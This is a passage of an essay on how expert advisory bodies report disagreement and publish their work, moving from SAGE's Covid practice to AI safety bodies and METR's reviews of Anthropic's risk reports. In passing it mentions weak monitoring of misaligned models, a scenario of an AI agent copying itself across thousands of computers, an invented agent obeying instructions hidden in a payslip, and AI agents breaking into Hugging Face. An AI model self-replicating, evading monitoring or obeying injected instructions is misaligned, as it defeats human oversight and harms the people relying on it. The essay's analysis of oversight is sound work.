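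Angela McLean, who co-chaired the modelling group SPI-M-O, told the Inquiry that a consensus is "not the same as reaching a compromise view". If half the modellers expect 2,000 hospital admissions a day and half expect 10,000, a compromise would be 6,000, which none of them believes. Whitty thought SAGE should give the central view and, where necessary, the spread of opinion around it.

In practice, most SAGE minutes did not state how confident the group was in its conclusions. Whitty said SAGE should have distinguished high from low confidence more consistently from the beginning. The minutes also left out minority opinions, so readers could not tell whether everyone present had accepted a conclusion or only most of them.

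### The arguments for and against consensus

Mark Woolhouse, a member of SPI-M-O, thought SAGE and its sub-groups put "too much emphasis on consensus and too little on minority views". He argued that giving ministers a single view leaves them too few options and steers them towards one decision.

Jonathan Van-Tam, then a Deputy Chief Medical Officer for England, defended the method. He expected that a Prime Minister who received several scientific opinions would ask Vallance and Whitty which one to trust. The decision would then depend on one person's opinion instead of a view that many specialists had tested. This was a realistic worry about Boris Johnson, who, according to Vallance's notes from June 2020, found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand".

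Van-Tam's argument is strong against giving a minister unsorted opinions, but weaker against telling the minister what most members think, what a minority thinks, and which evidence would settle the disagreement. Johnson also heard dissenting views even though the minutes left them out. On 20 September 2020, the day before SAGE recommended a circuit breaker, he held a "challenge" meeting with dissenting scientists and Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell.

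Consensus also took time. Graham Medley, SPI-M-O's other co-chair, estimated the delay at no more than two calendar days, which Hallett considered worthwhile. If the epidemic was doubling every three to four days in March 2020, it grew by roughly 40% to 60% in two days. But Vallance and Whitty could give the Prime Minister an urgent warning before the minutes were ready.

Whitty acknowledged that losing minority views was a potential weakness, but pointed out that decision-makers had other ways to learn of them. He and Vallance tried to convey the range of opinion when they briefed ministers, and officials who observed SAGE heard the whole debate. Hallett thought the briefings helped only the people who attended them or received a record. She also found it unclear whether the officials felt able to challenge the minutes.

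The Scottish and Welsh advisory groups also aimed for consensus, but said so when they could not reach it. Andrew Morris, who chaired the Scottish group, found that highlighting uncertainty went against the normal practice of giving government a single best prediction. Some of the pressure to sound certain therefore came from the people receiving the advice.

Hallett concluded that, on balance, consensus had worked, and that recording every variation in opinion would have taken too long in a crisis. She wants future minutes to state how confident the group is, make uncertainties clearer and explain what causes them. She also wants advisers to present a range of options, with advice on each, and let ministers choose.

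Her recommendations would improve the minutes but don't fully answer Woolhouse. A group might report "medium confidence" because all twelve members are moderately sure, or because eight are certain and four think they are wrong. In the second case, a minister might want to hear more from the four before deciding. The minutes could record a dissenting view whenever accepting it would change the advice, which would take much less time than recording every disagreement.

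Advisers also need to distinguish confidence from probability. A tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and everyone is confident in that figure. Experts who have barely tested an AI model might also put the chance of a serious failure at 50%, but a week of testing could change their estimate to 5% or 90%. In the benefits department's case, the advisers' estimate was 15% and the minister's threshold for requiring approvals was 10%. If the advisers had little confidence in their estimate, another test could easily change the decision and might be worth waiting for.

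### The charge of groupthink

In October 2021 two House of Commons committees published *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date*, which criticised Britain's early policy of slowing the virus's spread instead of trying to stop it. Official scientists and the government had agreed on this policy, and the committees took their agreement as a sign of groupthink. They thought this groupthink had made Britain less open to what other countries were doing, particularly in East Asia.

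The UK Covid-19 Inquiry made a similar criticism of pre-pandemic planning in its Module 1 report of July 2024. It found that advisers had too little freedom to express differing views, that outsiders did too little to challenge them, and that groupthink often undermined their advice. The Inquiry recommended regular use of red teams, groups that look for faults in a plan before the government relies on it.

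John Edmunds, who had served on SAGE, SPI-M and NERVTAG, called groupthink "really just another way of saying consensus" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from module 1 of the Covid inquiry*, a collection of scientists' comments for journalists. He conceded that more emphasis on certainty and uncertainty would have shown disagreement better, and that planners had not applied that emphasis consistently before the pandemic. He also thought the chairs should perhaps have asked whether their committees were answering the right questions, since officials' requests tended to narrow the options.

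Thomas House, another SPI-M-O member, objected that the Inquiry had blamed groupthink for "expert consensus positions that turned out to be largely correct". He recalled that under President George W. Bush, American planners had proposed measures resembling lockdown, and that the Obama administration had shelved them. Experts had serious doubts about whether such measures would work and how much harm they would do. On his account, the advisers had considered lockdown and had good reasons to hesitate.

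Woolhouse accepted the charge, as did Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, who blamed a British scientific establishment that deferred too much to people with titles. But Clarke also pointed out that nobody knows how much dissent there was, because the minutes did not record it.

Edmunds is right that agreement alone does not prove groupthink. Astronomers agree that the Earth orbits the Sun because they have tested the idea, whereas a group caught in groupthink leaves its shared belief untested. House's defence does not rule out groupthink, because a group can reach the right answer without testing it.

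The Commons committees inferred groupthink largely from the advisers' agreement, which is weak evidence. Narrow recruitment made groupthink more likely, but the minutes would look much the same whether the members had argued at length or not at all. Recording serious objections would therefore also protect advisers who had tested their conclusions properly, since they could show critics which alternatives they had rejected and why.

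### Thuringia's alternative

The expert committee in the German state of Thuringia noted in its papers how contested each point was, without recording the whole debate, according to the study of German committees by Braun and colleagues. Politicians had to justify departing from unanimous advice.

Marking each point "unanimous" or "disputed" answers much of Van-Tam's worry. Politicians could see which advice every expert supported, and could not quietly replace it with a more convenient opinion. Where the experts disagreed, the politicians knew they were choosing between positions that serious people held. Adding these labels also takes far less time than writing down everyone's argument.

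However, a government could get around this rule by appointing one reliable contrarian, since a single objection is enough to free politicians from having to justify themselves. Members who want to keep a point unanimous may also weaken it until it has almost no content. The duty to justify could instead apply whenever all but one or two members agree, with each dissenter giving a reason in a sentence or two.

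The German study shows that a committee can work this way, but nobody has compared the resulting decisions with those based on consensus statements.

### Forecasts, scenarios and worst cases

Even when advisers agree, they can mislead ministers who misunderstand what a figure means. A forecast estimates what will happen, while a scenario estimates what would happen under stated conditions, which may never come about. Suppose hospitals admit 1,000 patients a day and the number doubles every two weeks. In a scenario with no new restrictions, admissions reach 8,000 a day after six weeks. A forecaster who expects the government to impose restrictions might predict a peak of 3,000. If the government does so and admissions peak at 3,000, the forecast was right, but this doesn't show that the scenario was wrong, because its condition of no new restrictions wasn't met.

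The British government confused scenarios with predictions in autumn 2020, when it used SPI-M-O's draft worst-case scenarios to justify a second lockdown. Those drafts assumed no countermeasures, so nobody should have expected their figures to come true once a lockdown began. Whitty said the modellers had never presented them as predictions. The modeller Neil Ferguson told the Inquiry that the hostility his colleagues then faced was part of a wider portrayal of them as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers".

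Modellers could reduce the confusion by putting the condition in the same sentence as the number, as in "8,000 admissions a day if nothing changes". A label at the top of a chart is easily lost when someone copies the number into a speech.

A worst case can also be far too mild. David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at Cambridge, told the Science Media Centre that the British government's 2017 risk register put the reasonable worst case for a new infectious disease such as SARS at several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. By the end of 2023, more than 230,000 people in the UK had died with Covid-19 on their death certificates. An official review in 2010 had already criticised the focus on single scenarios.

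In *Science and policy in extremis* (2021), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that SAGE's main mistake in early 2020 was relying too heavily on one set of reasonable worst-case assumptions. He does not think SAGE lacked caution, and he proposes giving worst-case thinking a smaller role in emergency planning. A worst case is useful for deciding how many hospital beds to prepare, for example, but a minister choosing between policies needs to compare their likely results.

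Similarly, a scenario in which an AI agent copies itself onto thousands of computers can help officials test whether they could shut the agent down. To recommend whether the government should license developers or pause their work, advisers also need to estimate how likely the scenario is under each policy, and what losses each policy would cause if the danger never appeared.

### How the AI reports express disagreement

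AI advisers have more disagreement to report than pandemic advisers did, including about which dangers are realistic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) usually states that "experts disagree" and then summarises the positions. For instance, some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses from AI, while others think employment and wages could fall a great deal. This is more candid than SAGE's minutes, but a minister can't tell how many experts hold each position or which position has better evidence. The text also doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio or any other individual writer.

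The report is more informative where it gives numbers. Researchers asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median AI forecasting expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, said 8%. The report also gives an estimate of 18% if AI comes to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. This is presumably the superforecasters' estimate, since the experts' was already 20%. If so, doubts about AI's research ability explain part of the superforecasters' scepticism, but they would still think such rapid progress unlikely even if AI could outperform researchers in this way.

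Readers can also check numerical forecasts against what happens. Bengio and colleagues cite experts who saw a 50% chance that AI would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2030. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported in July that the best score had already reached 88%, on a set that included harder problems. A panel's median forecast can therefore be badly wrong, and a minister should not assume that forecasters are right because they agree.

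Bengio and colleagues present four OECD scenarios for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses humans at cognitive tasks by 2030. The report calls all four plausible but gives no probabilities, so planners can use them to test whether a plan would work in each scenario, but not to decide how much to spend on each. In the stall scenario, progress stops after 2025 with AI able to handle tasks that take people hours. The best models have already passed that level, so the scenario needs revising.

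#### The UN Panel's wording

The UN Panel's mandate covers scientific disagreements as well as consensus. Its preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". In the disclaimer, members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). Readers can tell that some of the forty members disagreed with something, but not what it was or how many objected.

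The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and economy-wide productivity, its use by terrorists to make biological weapons, and whether governance measures work. The list is useful, but it gives only examples and omits loss of control, one of the most disputed questions in the field. The report also lacks regular confidence ratings, so a tentative finding can look as firm as a well-tested one.

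Its treatment of economic growth comes closest to what Hallett recommended, because it explains why experts disagree. In a large survey, most of the disagreement was about how a given pace of AI progress would affect the economy, and only a small part was about the pace itself. A finance minister could conclude that better evidence on how firms and workers adapt would be more useful than another forecast of AI's abilities.

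But the same passage shows how easily different measurements can look like disagreement. The Panel lists an estimate of productivity growth over ten years alongside estimates of national income and total output. It also describes a survey figure of 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but in the footnote the figure appears to be overall productivity growth. If the footnote is right, AI's contribution is smaller than the main text suggests.

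The Panel may also have explained away a real dispute about jobs. One study found a roughly 15% relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The Panel treats the difference as evidence that national institutions shape AI's effects. That could be true, but the results could also differ because the studies covered different workers or used different methods. A Thuringian paper would have marked the interpretation as disputed if any member had doubted it.

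#### Acting before the evidence is clear

Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues give these two risks similar weight and recommend planning for several possible futures.

The UN Panel leans further towards action. It warns that conclusive evidence may arrive too late, that some mistakes are irreversible, and that AI agents are a change that "demands action". It also thinks that most of the necessary policy tools already exist. The Panel's position may be right, but it depends on a judgement about whether acting too early or too late would be worse, and the Panel could have stated that judgement openly.

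At the report's launch, António Guterres went further, declaring that "the science is here" and telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). As Secretary-General he can urge governments to act, but his audience could easily have thought that the scientists had settled the matter. British ministers created the same confusion when they claimed to be following the science.

Advisers can help governments act early by separating measures that are easy to reverse from those that aren't. A government can repeal a rule requiring companies to report AI incidents, and the reports would supply some of the missing evidence. A ban on large data centres would be harder to undo, because companies might build them abroad. Experts who disagree about the size of the danger could still agree on the reporting rule.

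### Two forecasts of advanced AI

Two forecasts from 2026 seem to be decades apart, and a minister who saw only the headlines might think one of them must be badly wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave 2050 as the date for a very capable kind of AI. In November, Digg reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%.

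But the forecasts concern different milestones. Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The institute asked about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could match a typical person long before it outperformed top tax lawyers, architects and mathematicians.

| Milestone | Legg | The institute's median expert |
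|---|---|---|
| Matches typical people at cognitive tasks | 65% before 2028 | No comparable figure |
| Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | No comparable figure | 2050 |

Filling in the empty cells would show how much of the gap comes from different definitions and how much from different beliefs. Legg's 65% implies that his median date for the easier milestone is 2027 at the latest, at least 23 years before the experts' date for the harder one. If he gave 2035 for the harder milestone, the definition would account for eight of those 23 years and a real difference in belief for the other 15. If he gave 2047, the split would be 20 and three.

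The forecasts also differ in form, because the experts' date assumes that the milestone arrives this century. If they thought the chance of that was 80%, their overall probability by 2050 would be 40%, not 50%. The median also doesn't show how much the experts' answers varied, and some of them may agree with Legg. The experts answered in April and May, so Legg had about six more months of AI progress to consider.

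Now suppose a twelve-member group has to advise a government on these forecasts. With Hallett's additions, its consensus statement might read:

> AI that matches typical people at cognitive tasks could arrive before 2028, but the date is very uncertain (low confidence). AI that beats leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation will probably come later (high confidence), perhaps decades later (low confidence). Forecasts differ because people define the milestones differently and disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development. The government could prepare a response plan now, wait for better evidence, or commission forecasts of both milestones every six months.

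A Thuringian paper would divide the advice into separate points. The votes here are invented.

| Point | How contested | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The two published forecasts do not contradict each other | Unanimous | They concern different milestones |
| The government should have a tested response plan by the end of 2027 | Unanimous | A plan is cheap compared with being unprepared, and remains useful if AI develops slowly |
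| Minimal AGI is more likely than not before 2028 | 4 agree, 7 disagree, 1 undecided | Supporters stress how quickly AI has learned to do longer tasks; opponents stress its unreliability on messy work |
| The harder milestone will follow within ten years of the easier one | 6 agree, 6 disagree | Members disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research |

The consensus statement is easier to read at a press conference, but it omits that a third of the group thinks Minimal AGI is more likely than not before 2028. It also presents the response plan as one option among several, although every member supports it. Under Thuringia's rule, a minister who decided against the plan would have to explain why. The minister could accept either group's view of the dates, but could not claim that the experts had settled the question.

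The group could put the consensus statement at the top of the paper and the table underneath. It should also agree now on which tests a system would have to pass to count as Minimal AGI. Otherwise, in January 2028, the four members and the seven could each claim to have been right.

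## Deciding what to publish and when

Outsiders can learn who disagreed, and why, only if the record is published. An advisory body can publish its membership list, its minutes, the evidence it relied on and its final advice, and each carries a different risk. Naming members can expose them to abuse, and publishing detailed minutes can make them less frank. Evidence may contain secrets, and advice may put pressure on a minister who hasn't yet decided. A government that makes one decision for all four will probably apply the strictest rule to everything, as the British government did in early 2020.

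### SAGE's first four months

According to Hallett, SAGE had been meeting for eight weeks when the government published the first batch of its papers on 20 March 2020, three days before the lockdown. A second batch followed on 30 March. On 4 May the government named the participants who had agreed to be named, and on 29 May it published the minutes of every meeting so far. From then on, minutes and papers normally came out within two weeks, unless ministers were still considering the policy or publication would endanger national security.

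Outside scientists could not read the minutes of SAGE's pre-lockdown meetings until late May, 67 days after the lockdown began. Before then, they could read some of the papers, but not the conclusions SAGE had agreed and sent to ministers. By the time they could check those conclusions for mistakes, it was too late to affect the lockdown decision.

Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told the Inquiry that the established practice was to release SAGE's minutes only once a crisis was over. Officials were also worried about security and wanted ministers to be able to consider their options in private. The decision about publication belonged to the Cabinet Office, not to SAGE.

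The old practice did little harm in the short emergencies SAGE had dealt with before, because the minutes came out fairly soon. During Covid-19 it would have kept the minutes secret for two years. Vallance began the process that led to their publication, and later agreed that it should have started "from the very beginning". Hallett heard that most SAGE participants would also have welcomed this.

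The best argument for secrecy is that ministers need time to consider advice in private. If advice to close schools becomes public on the day it arrives, a minister may have to respond publicly before deciding what to do. Officials might also ask their most awkward questions by phone to keep them out of the record. But this justifies only a short delay in publishing advice on decisions that ministers have yet to make. It isn't a reason to withhold a membership list or a paper on how long the virus survives on door handles.

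### Independent SAGE

In spring 2020 Sir David King, chief scientific adviser from 2000 to 2007, convened Independent SAGE, a group of scientists that assessed the government's strategy and gave its own advice in public. Susan Michie, a psychologist who sat on both SPI-B and Independent SAGE, told the Inquiry that the "main reason" for the new group was the secrecy surrounding SAGE's membership, minutes and reports.

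A rival group can examine options that ministers have not asked their official advisers about. In July 2020, for example, Independent SAGE called for the UK to aim for "zero Covid", which meant eliminating the virus from the country. It could also explain its reasoning to journalists without worrying about revealing confidential government discussions.

But the similar names made it easy to mistake Independent SAGE's recommendations for official advice. Its members had chosen one another, without even an official body's imperfect selection process, and they did not see everything that SAGE saw. They also campaigned for particular policies, which made it harder for the public to tell the evidence from the group's own priorities. SAGE's members had a related problem, but they left the final policy recommendation to others.

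Earlier publication might have kept Independent SAGE from forming, but perhaps only for a while. The group kept working well after SAGE began publishing, so its members evidently had other reasons to continue, including disagreement with the government's policy. Publishing an official body's evidence lets critics argue about what it means instead of guessing what it contains, but the body can't expect openness to silence them.

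### The rest of the UK

The other three UK governments made different choices.

| Advisory group | Minutes | Papers and advice |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government Covid-19 Advisory Group | Short summaries from the outset; full minutes from 2 November 2020 | Published on only two occasions |
| Welsh Technical Advisory Group | Published from May 2020 | Nearly all published from May 2020 |
| Northern Ireland's Strategic Intelligence Group | Not published | Passed to ministers in confidential papers |

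Scotland is a good example of why publishing minutes and publishing advice need separate decisions. The public could read a summary of each meeting almost from the start, but could rarely read the advice that came out of it.

Wales was the most open of the three. It also began publishing its Chief Medical Officer's advice notes in May 2020. Rob Orford, who chaired the Welsh group, admitted that the minutes were "not perfect", because the secretariat was overworked and had no specialist training in writing them. Hallett thought that publication helped people in Wales understand the reasons for lockdowns and social distancing, though she cites no evidence of how many people read the documents. A body that promises quick publication needs to pay someone to write clear minutes.

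In Northern Ireland, not even ministers in the governing Executive received the group's minutes. Arlene Foster, then First Minister, said neither its membership nor its work was transparent. Her deputy, Michelle O'Neill, told the Inquiry she was still unsure whether the briefings she heard were her advisers' own reading of SAGE's work or the views of their counterparts elsewhere in the UK. Foster thought ministers should have had access to the minutes and to the reasons for any dissent.

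The ministers share some of the blame. Hallett found no evidence that they ever asked for the papers. Routine publication would have helped them too, since ministers can't ask for papers they don't know exist.

### Germany's blacked-out minutes

From the start of the pandemic, Germany's Robert Koch Institute published its advice but not the minutes of its internal crisis team. The online magazine Multipolar sued for the minutes and in March 2024 published the version it obtained, in which the institute had blacked out many passages.

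A passage from 16 March 2020 caused particular trouble. It recorded that the institute had prepared a higher assessment of the risk from the virus and would publish it once a certain person gave a signal. A black bar covered the name, and many readers suspected it was a politician's. Later releases showed that the person was Lars Schaade, then the institute's vice-president, but critics went on to ask whether the health ministry had told him when to give the signal.

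The institute may simply have wanted to protect its staff. But a black bar labelled "employee's name" would have protected Schaade just as well and given readers much less reason to suspect a politician. The four-year delay added to the suspicion, because by 2024 people were reading hurried notes from the first weeks of the pandemic knowing what had happened next, and some were looking for evidence of a deception.

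### When only the science is public

The British government eventually published SAGE's work but not the economic advice that ministers received alongside it. Hallett thinks this could have misled people into believing that science was the only basis for decisions. In summer 2020, for instance, economic considerations strongly influenced the decisions to ease restrictions in England and to shorten the distance people had to keep from one another.

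Hallett has no survey of what people believed, and the slogan "following the science" would have misled them even if the economic papers had been public. A more certain harm is that outside economists could not point out the gaps in the Treasury's work while there was still time to fill them.

A government could make the same mistake with AI if it published its AI institute's safety tests but kept private the advice that blocking a new model would help foreign competitors. If it then allowed the release, the public would probably conclude that the model had passed the tests comfortably, when ministers may have accepted a serious risk for the sake of the economy. Economic and social advice should therefore be published on the same timetable as technical advice.

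### Naming the advisers

Many British advisers suffered threats and harassment. Two men assaulted Christopher Whitty in a London park in June 2021, and he needed police protection for nine months. Jonathan Van-Tam received threats that someone would cut his family's throats, and the police asked the family to consider moving out for a few days. Photographers waited outside some scientists' houses, and some press coverage gave enough detail to identify a home address.

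Whitty thought governments should publish scientific advice by default, but he was more cautious about naming advisers. He argued that the risks could outweigh the benefits if people targeted the scientists or their families, or if the best scientists then refused to advise. Devi Sridhar, who sat on the Scottish group and received death threats, told the Inquiry that she did not know whether she would serve on such a group again.

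These cases are alarming, but they are weak evidence that publishing a list of members is dangerous. Whitty and Van-Tam appeared regularly at televised press conferences, and Sridhar often spoke to the media, so they would have been well known anyway. Nobody seems to have compared the abuse of prominent advisers with the abuse of scientists named only in SAGE's records. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking for conflicts of interest, as happened with the WHO's secret committee in 2009.

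A body can publish its members' names by default and withhold the name of a member who faces a credible threat. It would still publish that person's discipline, type of employer and financial interests, in terms general enough to hide their identity. Someone outside the body should check the member's full declaration of interests. The exception should not cover members who merely dislike publicity, since almost anyone might prefer to give controversial advice anonymously.

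### Does openness raise trust?

Hallett says that transparency builds trust. She quotes John Edmunds, the SAGE modeller, who warned that secrecy leads to speculation and then distrust. Her claim is plausible, but the experimental evidence is mixed.

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 people in Denmark and the United States. Participants read either vague, reassuring information about a vaccine or clear information about its good or bad features. Clear information about bad features made people less willing to have the vaccine but more inclined to trust the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to have the vaccine.

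Admitting uncertainty also seems to do little damage to trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues report five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Adding a numerical range to a figure hardly reduced trust in the figure or its source. Expressing the uncertainty only in words reduced trust somewhat more.

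*The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea in which giving people more information about government had a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust. People who learn more about how a government works may find things they don't like.

These experiments measured people's immediate reactions to a short text, not the effect of publishing a committee's minutes during a crisis. SAGE's minutes reached most of the public through journalists, if at all. A designer should therefore not promise ministers that openness will make them more popular. The better argument for publishing is that outsiders can find mistakes while there is still time to correct them, even if most people never read the work.

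### The government's qualified promise

Hallett recommended that in a major emergency the UK's four governments routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice "at the earliest opportunity", together with the minutes of expert groups. She allowed exceptions for good reasons, such as personal safety, national security, commercial confidentiality and legal advice.

The UK Government replied in March 2026 that it would publish SAGE's papers and minutes "as and when appropriate". The Government Office for Science would try to do so as soon as practicable, after removing sensitive information. The reply contains no similar commitment on economic advice. Much of the reply is about other public information, such as a website on preparing for emergencies and scripts of health advice for a national power cut.

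The government also wants to be able to withhold advice if sharing it could cause harm. Ministers would weigh the nature of the emergency, the maturity of the advice and public opinion. Maturity is a sensible consideration, because an unchecked first draft may contain errors. Public opinion is a much more dangerous one, because a minister who has rejected popular advice could cite public opinion as a reason to hide it.

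The phrase "as and when appropriate" also sets no deadline, so nobody could show that the government had published late. A fixed default deadline, even a fairly generous one, would be better because officials would have to justify each delay.

### Company secrets and dangerous details

AI advisers have more information to keep private than most pandemic advisers did. If they describe exactly how a tester got around a model's safeguards, a criminal may be able to copy the method. Much of their evidence also belongs to companies, which may share it only if it stays private.

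METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has published several assessments under such conditions. In October 2026 it reviewed a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which Anthropic had published in redacted form in August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's fuller internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

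Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low that misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) would cause a catastrophe. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and had much less confidence in the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

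The redactions therefore made the monitoring look better to the public than it did to people who had seen everything. Jurkovic and colleagues partly corrected this by telling readers which way the hidden examples had moved their view, without revealing the examples.

Over eleven weeks that autumn, METR staff worked at Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could not check much of the reasoning behind the estimate.

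A true statement can mislead when the figures behind it are secret. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the fuller internal report was just below two, though someone reading only the public wording could easily imagine 1.3. Anthropic judged this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, yet thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

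The terms for outside reviewers seem to be improving. A note in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

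Such a note can be short. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states in one sentence that no redactions mattered to its conclusions beyond those noted in the text.

Giving a trusted evaluator confidential access can't replace publishing the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about "verifying" companies' safety claims, because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with published standards, but AI evaluators have to use judgement, and other researchers can't improve on that judgement without seeing the evidence.

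But a company that expects everything it shares to become public will share less. Anthropic might not have let METR spend eleven weeks inside the company if it had no right to redact. The realistic aim for an advisory body with no legal power to demand evidence is to see as much as possible, publish most of it, and be honest about what it withholds.

### Secret rules for testing models

Governments sometimes keep the rules secret as well as the results. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. In November The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework.

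It is reasonable to keep test questions secret, because a developer could train its model to pass them. This doesn't justify hiding which companies take part, who sees the results or what officials may do if a model performs badly. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether the tests are strict or whether taking part is really voluntary. A government could publish the rules on these matters in full and put the test questions in a confidential annex.

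### A disclosure schedule

An AI safety advisory body could adopt the following schedule before its first meeting. The 14-day limit for minutes comes from SAGE's practice after May 2020, and the other limits are judgements.

| Information | Normal release | Allowed exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Members' names, employers and interests | Before the first meeting, or within three days of it in an emergency | A credible threat to a member or their family |
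| Minutes | 14 days after the meeting | Personal details, legal advice and anything that qualifies for an exception elsewhere in the table |
| Evidence | On the same day as the advice that relies on it | Details that would help someone cause harm; genuine trade secrets |
| Final advice | On the day of the minister's decision, and at most 28 days after the minister receives it | A specific danger to national security |

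The 28-day limit gives the minister time to think, but prevents the government from hiding advice by never making a decision. In a fast-moving emergency, seven days would be better. Minutes should record the arguments for and against each conclusion without naming the speakers, so that members can change their minds without embarrassment.

Officials can avoid many redactions by sorting information as they write. METR (2026) assigns its information to six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. An advisory body could manage with three levels: public, delayed and restricted. If authors put dangerous details in a separate annex from the start, the body can publish the main paper without redactions.

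A company or department that wants a redaction should have five working days to request it in writing and give a reason. The body's chair can accept or refuse, and an independent reviewer, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, should settle any disagreement. The reviewer needs to read the paper both with and without the proposed cuts, as METR did for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and ask whether someone who saw only the public version would reach a different conclusion. Embarrassment and public opinion should not count as reasons for a redaction. A minister could overrule the reviewer, but only in a signed public statement. Every redaction should lapse after six months unless the reviewer renews it.

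Whenever the body withholds something, it should publish a note with the type of information, the effect on its conclusions and the date of the next review. In the benefits department's case, the invented figures included an agent that obeyed instructions hidden in a payslip once in every 20 attempts. The advisers could publish that rate but withhold the method, and add this note:

> We have withheld a test method because it could help people commit fraud. The withheld material made us less confident in the department's checks. We will review this decision on 1 March, or sooner if the developer fixes the flaw.

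Even this reveals to fraudsters that a method exists. For a very dangerous flaw, the reviewer could delay the note and the rate by up to 30 days while the developer works on a fix. The body should publish the number of delayed notes each year to discourage overuse.

Some AI bodies will need these exceptions much more than others. The UN Panel works from existing research, so it should rarely have to withhold evidence and could publish its working groups' minutes within the normal 14 days. The British and American institutes test unreleased models and depend on developers' cooperation, so they will withhold much more. They should agree on the publication schedule with each developer before testing begins, when neither side knows whether the results will be embarrassing.

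## A worked example: an advisory group for an AI emergency

A disclosure schedule is useful only if a body exists to follow it when a crisis begins. Unlike SAGE, none of the AI bodies is designed for emergencies, and this mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The UN Panel's brief on the incident was quick for an international panel, but it appeared two months after OpenAI's announcement, so a minister deciding what to do in the first week would have needed advice from somebody else.

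### What Britain could use now

Britain could convene SAGE for an AI incident under its existing rules. The UK Government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024) covers every kind of civil emergency, including overseas ones that affect British interests. SAGE has already advised on volcanic ash, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the 2018 Salisbury attack. Only COBR, the government's emergency committee, can activate SAGE, but the Government Chief Scientific Adviser may call a "precautionary SAGE" about an imminent or escalating risk before COBR meets. A precautionary SAGE is probably the better route for AI, because an attack by an AI agent can look like ordinary hacking for days.

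Under the guidance, the lead department for a known risk should identify likely participants in advance. An AI incident may have no clear lead department, since it could involve computer security, health records and a foreign company at once. In such cases the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister on who should lead, and coordinates the response in the meantime.

National risk plans treat AI mainly as a slow-moving problem. In a ministerial answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) described AI as a "chronic risk" in the 2025 National Risk Register. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* has chapters on AI, climate change and biodiversity loss. Jarvis added that a separate register of AI risks included loss-of-control scenarios, but the department that kept it no longer exists. When an MP asked how the government coordinated its preparations for such scenarios,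 Narayan (2026), in another answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to research by AISI.

The July 2026 edition of the risk register added seven risks, including several cyber threats. Defence Online (2026) reported that AI was making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common. The UK Government has drafted an operational plan for each catastrophic risk, so it would probably first respond to an AI incident using the plan for whatever was damaged, such as a computer network or the power supply. That plan would work for restoring the service, but the people running it might not think to check whether the same model was active elsewhere.

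### Europe and the United States

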